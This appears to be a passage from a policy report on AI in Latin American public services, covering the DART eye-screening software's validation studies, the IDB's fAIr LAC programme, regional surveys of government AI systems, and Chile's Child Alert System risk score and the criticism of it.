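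A public-private partnership prototyped and piloted the eye-screening software DART between 2015 and 2017, according to *DART* (2019), a case study by Laboratorio de Gobierno, the Chilean government's innovation laboratory. The public health network began using it in 2018. A technician photographs each eye twice and uploads the pictures. One neural network looks for swelling in the centre of the retina and another for damaged vessels, and the software combines their outputs into a probability for each eye. If either probability passes a deliberately low threshold, an ophthalmologist reviews the photographs remotely and decides whether the patient needs an appointment. Nobody reviews the other patients' photographs, so DART automates the decision for patients it clears and provides decision support for the rest.

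DART's developer, TeleDx, tested it with a protocol from the health ministry (Arenas-Cavalli, Abarca and colleagues, 2021, *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool*). Doctors at a Santiago hospital ran their own test (Ibáñez-Bruron, Cruzat and colleagues, 2021, *Exactitud de tamizaje de retinopatía diabética*). Medical technology students ran a third at a clinic in Cerro Navia (Cabrera Pereira, Aracena González and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluación del tecnólogo médico y sistema DART como primer filtro*). Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears.

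| Study | Cases | What counted as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arenas-Cavalli and colleagues | 1,123 exams | Any sign, or an unreadable photograph | 94.6% | 74.3% |
| Ibáñez-Bruron and colleagues | 370 patients | Severe disease | 100% | 55.4% |
| Cabrera Pereira and colleagues | 173 patients | Any suspicion of retinopathy | 40.8% | 89.9% |

The ministry had required at least 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, so DART easily passed its official test. In the later results from the hospital, DART caught all 34 severe cases but also flagged 150 other patients. Some of those had milder retinopathy, which the researchers did not count as disease. But only 55 patients in the sample had it, so at least 95 of the 150 had no retinopathy. Hospital-trained technologists caught 33 of the 34 severe cases and wrongly flagged only 28 patients. Even when the researchers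 counted the mildest signs as a flag, the technologists' specificity was 74.4%.

EyeArt, an American system, had much higher specificity than DART on photographs from the same hospital study, but most of the gap seems to come from what each system reports rather than how well it detects disease. *Uso de inteligencia artificial en el tamizaje de retinopatía diabética* (Ibañez-Bruron, Cruzat and colleagues, 2024) reports 100% sensitivity and 84% specificity for EyeArt. EyeArt grades severity, and the researchers counted only probable severe cases and unreadable photographs as flags. Their published counts imply that if EyeArt had flagged every sign of disease, as TeleDx designed DART to do, its specificity would have been about 56%, almost the same as DART's. Because the choice of target variable matters here too, a ministry that wants to find people who need treatment should buy a system that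 grades severity.

The Cerro Navia result is more worrying, because DART missed 29 of 49 affected eyes. The evidence is weak, because the sample was small, the counts in the text don't match those in the table, and the students were comparing the software with the judgement of their own profession. Still, the gap between this result and 94.6% is too large to attribute to these problems with confidence, and repeating the test at a dozen clinics would cost the ministry little.

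The official test compared DART with ophthalmologists who read photographs, not with a direct examination of the eye. Segovia, Salinas-Toro and colleagues (2025) also criticize this comparison in *Amending AI Software Accuracy for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Using Conditional Probability*. They recalculated DART's sensitivity as 85%, 76% and 66%, assuming that the ophthalmologists catch 90%, 80% and 70% of cases, respectively. Their criticism is right, but they calculated these figures without testing new patients. They also assumed that DART catches none of the cases the ophthalmologists missed, so the figures are probably too low.

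The amount of work DART saves is also uncertain. ISCI's *DART*, a web page from an engineering institute that supported TeleDx, says the system clears 80% of exams on average. It cleared 60% in TeleDx's own test and 50% at the hospital. Nearly a fifth of the patients in TeleDx's sample and about a quarter of those at the hospital had some retinopathy, so a system could clear 80% only by being almost perfect or by missing people who had it. In Cerro Navia, DART cleared 85% of eyes and missed more than half of the affected ones.

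The hospital study also found a delay that accuracy figures don't measure. An ophthalmologist was supposed to review the photographs that DART had flagged, but after 11 months the reviews had still not arrived. By the manual's own test, flagging a photograph has little value if nobody has time to act on it. One hospital's experience may not be typical, and in Cerro Navia DART's results took 1.4 days on average. But Ibáñez-Bruron and colleagues estimate that more than 1.7 million people in Chile need screening every year, so even if DART halved the workload, ophthalmologists would still have to read the photographs of more than 850,000 people.

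In June 2021 the IDB put DART's use at more than 200,000 people with diabetes a year, and an undated press article, *La IA tiene en la mira las enfermedades oculares*, gives a total of 1,368,471 patients in Chile. One lesson in the IDB's entry is that results in full-scale clinical use can differ significantly from those in the laboratory. Among the staff who use DART, 63.2% of medical technologists found its information unclear, according to figures from their professional association that Segovia and colleagues cite. None of the studies followed patients to find out whether fewer of them went blind, the objective an official would have had to write on the sheet.

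## Policy recommendations and what governments have done since

The manual gives guidance for individual projects. The 2020 note sets out a wider plan for fAIr LAC to build a network of people who work on AI, train officials through real projects, and promote controls on quality and risk.

For the network, Cabrol and colleagues proposed expert advisers, partnerships, awareness campaigns and an online observatory of AI projects in social services. The observatory would include projects that the bank had not funded, so officials could find out what ministries in other countries had already tried. It was intended to spread successful cases, good practices and lessons. Failures deserve as much room, because officials about to buy a system can learn a lot from a ministry that abandoned one.

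The training plans included courses, guides and pilot projects, with funding, advice and mentors for the people running them. fAIr LAC would favour pilots that other places could adapt. Specialists from the bank and its regional network would assess whether each pilot was necessary and proportionate. This is a sensible check on proposals that start from the technology rather than a need, but the bank would be judging projects it also wanted to succeed.

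### From guides to binding law

The controls form a ladder. The note describes the four steps, and the last column shows what each can enforce in practice.

| Control | Who checks | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Guides | Nobody outside the project | Nothing |
| Self-regulation | The company or agency itself | Nothing, unless its own managers act |
| Standards with certification | An independent certifier | It gets no certificate |
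| Binding law | A regulator or court | The penalties or remedies in the law |

Under certification, an independent body's technical committee agrees on good practice, and an outside certifier checks that an organisation follows it. Companies want the certificate because it sets them apart from competitors. Ministries have less incentive to seek one because families can't apply to a competing ministry for benefits. A government could instead buy only certified systems, which would bind suppliers through their contracts.

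Cabrol and colleagues treat law as a long-term measure. To inform it, they propose regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a new technology operate under limited conditions to learn what rules it needs. They would start with self-regulation because leading companies meet the problems first and can try out a checklist faster than a government can amend a law. They admit that companies' incentives can conflict with the general welfare, so they want official standards and laws to follow.

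Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, objects that the OECD principles and similar efforts, among which it counts fAIr LAC, offer few recommendations and no means of enforcing them. The objection matters most to the people affected by agencies' decisions. If an agency fills in an ethics questionnaire and then wrongly refuses someone a pension, the questionnaire gives that person no right to see it, correct the data or appeal. Privacy and administrative law may still help, but only if the person finds out that software was involved.

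The argument from speed is also weaker for public agencies than for companies. A government can require its own ministries to test a system, publish the results and name someone to handle complaints without waiting for parliament.

### What fAIr LAC built

fAIr LAC had three hubs in 2019 and gained a fourth when Colombia joined. According to its *Who we are*, the partner in Uruguay is AGESIC, the government's digital agency, while in Costa Rica it is Cinde, which promotes foreign investment. AGESIC is much better placed to change how ministries work.

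The programme's kit, "fAIr LAC in a box", has five tools: the 2021 manual, a handbook for data scientists, an audit guide and two ethical self-assessments, one for public bodies and one for start-ups. The public-sector self-assessment is a questionnaire for identifying red flags. The audit guide, Aránguiz Villagrán's *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (2022), helps an organisation decide whether a system needs an audit and what the auditor should examine. The Inter-American Development Bank also offers an online course on responsible AI.

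It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed a government project. The kit includes testimonial videos, but these can't show how many agencies used a tool or what they would have done without it. Better evidence would be project plans from before and after the feasibility workshop, including any the agency dropped.

Chile has tried something similar with different tools. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and several public bodies developed ways to check systems for transparency and bias, in work that began with IDB Lab, the bank's innovation laboratory, in 2020. Chile's Ministerio de Hacienda published a notice inviting agencies to pilot these tools on projects in development or already in use. Testing them on real projects is a good idea, but an open invitation will tend to attract agencies that are already careful.

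### What governments use AI for

Governments went ahead with AI without waiting for the controls. Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz Cadena counted at least 735 AI systems that public bodies in the region had piloted or put into use over the past decade. Their chapter in Gutiérrez and Manrique's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) draws on public registers in six countries, reports by international organisations, academic articles and official websites. They classified each system by eight characteristics, including country, function and whether it used personal data.

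Colombia has 254 of the recorded systems, more than twice as many as Brazil, which has 112. The gap may reflect wider adoption in Colombia, but it may also reflect more complete data, because the researchers work at a Colombian university and had already built a detailed database of the country's systems. The count is therefore a minimum and a poor way to rank countries.

fAIr LAC's starting point, social services, accounts for a small part of the total. Health bodies run 66 of the systems, education bodies 56 and social protection bodies 27, which together make up a fifth. Sorted by what they contribute to government, 304 systems help with enforcing the law and only 14 with granting benefits. At least 54% use personal data.

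The chapter seems to have swapped two labels. It reports 547 systems that connect government with citizens and 253 that work within government, yet concludes that officials are the main users. The same project's mid-2025 update, Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues' *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (2025), lists 540 systems that work within government and 256 that connect it with citizens. That fits the conclusion and means that most people affected by these systems will never use one themselves.

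The update raises the total to 772 and lists 730 systems as active. Only 83% of the total are listed as in operation or in a pilot, so the status of roughly one system in nine is unclear. Peru's AnemiaApp shows how this can happen. It estimates a person's haemoglobin from a photograph of the lower eyelid and alerts the social development ministry to severe cases. fAIr LAC's observatory listed the ministry as a supporter, but Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena could not confirm the partnership still existed. If an observatory doesn't record when projects end, it will make AI look more successful than it is.

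Honduras and Guatemala have real versions of the dropout alert. In Honduras, a teacher can look up a pupil's risk of leaving school and the steps to take at that level. Schools with poor internet connections struggle to keep the records up to date, which could make the alerts less reliable for the pupils who most need them.

Public information on results is scarce. In Brazil, the comptroller's office reports that alerts from Alice, which searches public tenders for irregularities, led officials to change, suspend or cancel 58 tenders worth 8.61 billion reais between 2015 and 2022. This figure is the value of the tenders, not the money saved. In Colombia, Gutiérrez and colleagues found public information on results for only 23% of 400 automated systems, some of which use simpler automation instead of AI.

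### How Chile built its Child Alert System

Chile's Child Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez) ranks children by their risk of serious harm, and local children's offices use the ranking to decide which families to approach. The system responded to a decade of complaints about Chile's weak protections for children, recounted in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Technology & Human Rights* (2022). President Sebastián Piñera promised to strengthen those protections when he took office in 2018.

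Derechos Digitales reconstructed the system's history from official documents, interviews and freedom-of-information requests. Its account, which ends in late 2020, is critical of the system but quotes the developers' report at length.

In May 2018, María Paz Hermosilla, the director of GobLab UAI and later a co-author of the 2021 manual, invited Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to Chile. Vaithianathan had led work on a child-risk score for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, and she met officials from Chile's social development ministry to explain such models. The ministry published its tender for the system on 6 September. A week later, GobLab and the ministry held a seminar on the same kind of model. Vaithianathan spoke, and the undersecretary whose office was buying the system gave one of the welcome speeches.

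The two universities then submitted the only bid. They won the contract, worth 159 million pesos (about $231,000), on 26 October. Experience counted for 60% of the marks and price for 13%. There were no separate marks for ethics, and the ministry left the winner to identify the ethical issues.

Derechos Digitales thinks the tender looked tailored to the bidder. The record doesn't prove favouritism, since few teams anywhere had built such a score and the ministry had good reason to talk to one that had. But the ministry should have held those talks before opening the tender and written its own ethical requirements into it.

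### What the score predicts

The developers used records on about 3.9 million children who were 15 or younger in June 2016. Each record had 280 variables covering family circumstances, risks during pregnancy, schooling, crime near the home and past contact with SENAME, the state service for child protection and juvenile justice. They trained the model on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest.

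The developers tried several outcomes and got the best results from predicting which children the authorities would separate from their families within two years. That outcome is much narrower than the harm the government had set out to prevent. It also depends on the authorities noticing a problem, so a child whose abuse nobody reported would count as safe.

They chose LASSO regression, a fairly simple method that weights each variable and drops those that add little. It did at least as well as the more complex methods they tried. Given one child whom the authorities later separated and one whom they did not, the all-ages model scored the separated child higher about 94% of the time. The 5% of children with the highest scores included between 69% and 78% of those later separated, depending on age.

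This still leaves many false alarms, because separation is rare. Suppose the authorities separate 500 of every 100,000 children from their families. The 5% with the highest scores would be 5,000 children, and if 375 of the 500 were among them, the other 4,625 would not have been separated. Some of those families would welcome help anyway, but a case manager who took a high score as a sign of imminent separation would usually be wrong.

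The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the model does the job it was given. Past contact with SENAME was one of the best predictors, but the offices leave out children already in SENAME's network or the courts. Among children under four, the all-ages model identified 69% of those later separated when it had SENAME data and 40% when it did not. The ministry needs to know how accurate the model is for the children who stay on the list.

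### Criticism, replies and current use

A coordinator receives the ranked list and assigns families to case managers, who try to reach each family three times within ten working days. Families can refuse. If a family accepts, the case manager visits, assesses its needs and agrees a plan that lasts up to four months.

Derechos Digitales understates the score's role by describing it as just another input, on the grounds that coordinators and case managers make the final choice. In November 2020, 56.8% of the children receiving help had come through the score, 32% through an early-childhood programme and 11.2% through local professionals.

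The developers acknowledged that the model is better at detecting risk in poor families, who appear more often in government records, and may miss it in richer ones. They couldn't measure the gap well, because they had a socioeconomic classification for only 28.5% of the children. They argued that this was less worrying than bias in a parole system, since a high score leads to an offer of help rather than punishment.

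This is the best argument for the system, and it has some merit, because families can refuse the offer and those that accept may get support they didn't know about. But it depends on uninvited visits being harmless. Derechos Digitales points out that parents may feel watched or stigmatised, or start blaming each other, and it found no procedure for repairing such harm. Poor families would receive more of these visits even if every score were accurate, which is the unequal impact described in the 2020 note. Whether the extra visits are a burden or a benefit depends largely on how much the help improves children's lives.

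The developers' position on consent is weaker. They accepted that running a predictive model might require separate consent, but thought this mattered less in Chile, where families had long let the state use their data to rank them by income. But allowing that use did not mean families had agreed to predictions about their children. The system could also include families who had never joined the household register, and the offices' consent form did not mention risk scores.

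The ministry made all of this harder to settle by refusing to release the model's performance in use, or a breakdown of the flagged children by sex, age or income. Officials said it was hard to give more information about a tool still in its pilot phase, though that is when outsiders could have helped to find its faults. The developers themselves had advised the ministry to explain publicly how it protected the data and whether families could see and correct their records. A Chilean law article, Coddou Mc Manus and Smart Larraín's *La transparencia y la no discriminación en el Estado de bienestar digital*, is also mainly about opacity and discrimination.

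The IDB paid Eticas, the firm that audited LAURA, to audit the system. A 2020 IDB document recommended regular audits of social programmes such as this one. When Derechos Digitales finished its research, neither the audit's criteria nor its results were public. The LAURA audit is part of fAIr LAC's kit, but officials would learn more from an audit of a system that ranks children without asking their parents.

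The children's offices have since spread well beyond the 12 municipalities of the 2019 pilot. In 2025 the government planned to invite the last 69 communes to open one, according to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Primer Trimestre 2025* (2026). The offices now have a basis in law, which they lacked during the pilot. A March 2026 notice in Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2026), cites a regulation for the instrument that identifies children at risk, but this doesn't establish that the offices still use the 2019 model. CSDA's *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, a page from Vaithianathan's research centre, describes the centre's part only as a feasibility study and a proof of concept.

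### Slow progress towards binding rules

Chile has also tried non-binding guidance. In 2024 its transparency council issued recommendations on what public bodies should publish about their automated systems (Consejo para la Transparencia, *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). In September 2025 the council checked central government systems that influence access to subsidies, benefits or services. It found gaps in the available information (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado*, 2026). Agencies had had a common format for over a year, so they can no longer reasonably blame these gaps on a lack of guidance.

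Legislators across the region have proposed many AI rules but passed few. By mid-2025, Gutiérrez and colleagues had recorded 572 binding or proposed rules on AI, including laws, bills and decrees, across 20 countries and territories. Brazil had 203 of these rules. Most of the 572 were national bills still awaiting a decision, and new proposals had increased sharply since 2023, as generative AI spread. Cabrol and colleagues were right that law would be slow, but the delay also strengthens the case against relying on voluntary tools, because the "initial step" has already lasted more than five years.

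The IDB has since put more emphasis on regulation. In November 2023 it launched an expanded programme, fAIr LAC+ (Jamaica Observer, *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC*, 2023). The IDB said it would help policymakers write regulatory frameworks and would run sandboxes to test the effects of rules as well as technologies. The 2020 note had already proposed sandboxes.

A later IDB project combines regulation, pilots and training in Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay. Early Warning System lists it as *Accelerating AI Adoption in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a title that emphasizes speed. An agency under pressure to adopt AI quickly will find it harder to conclude that a project doesn't need it. The bank could counter this by treating a well-reasoned decision not to use AI as a successful pilot result.
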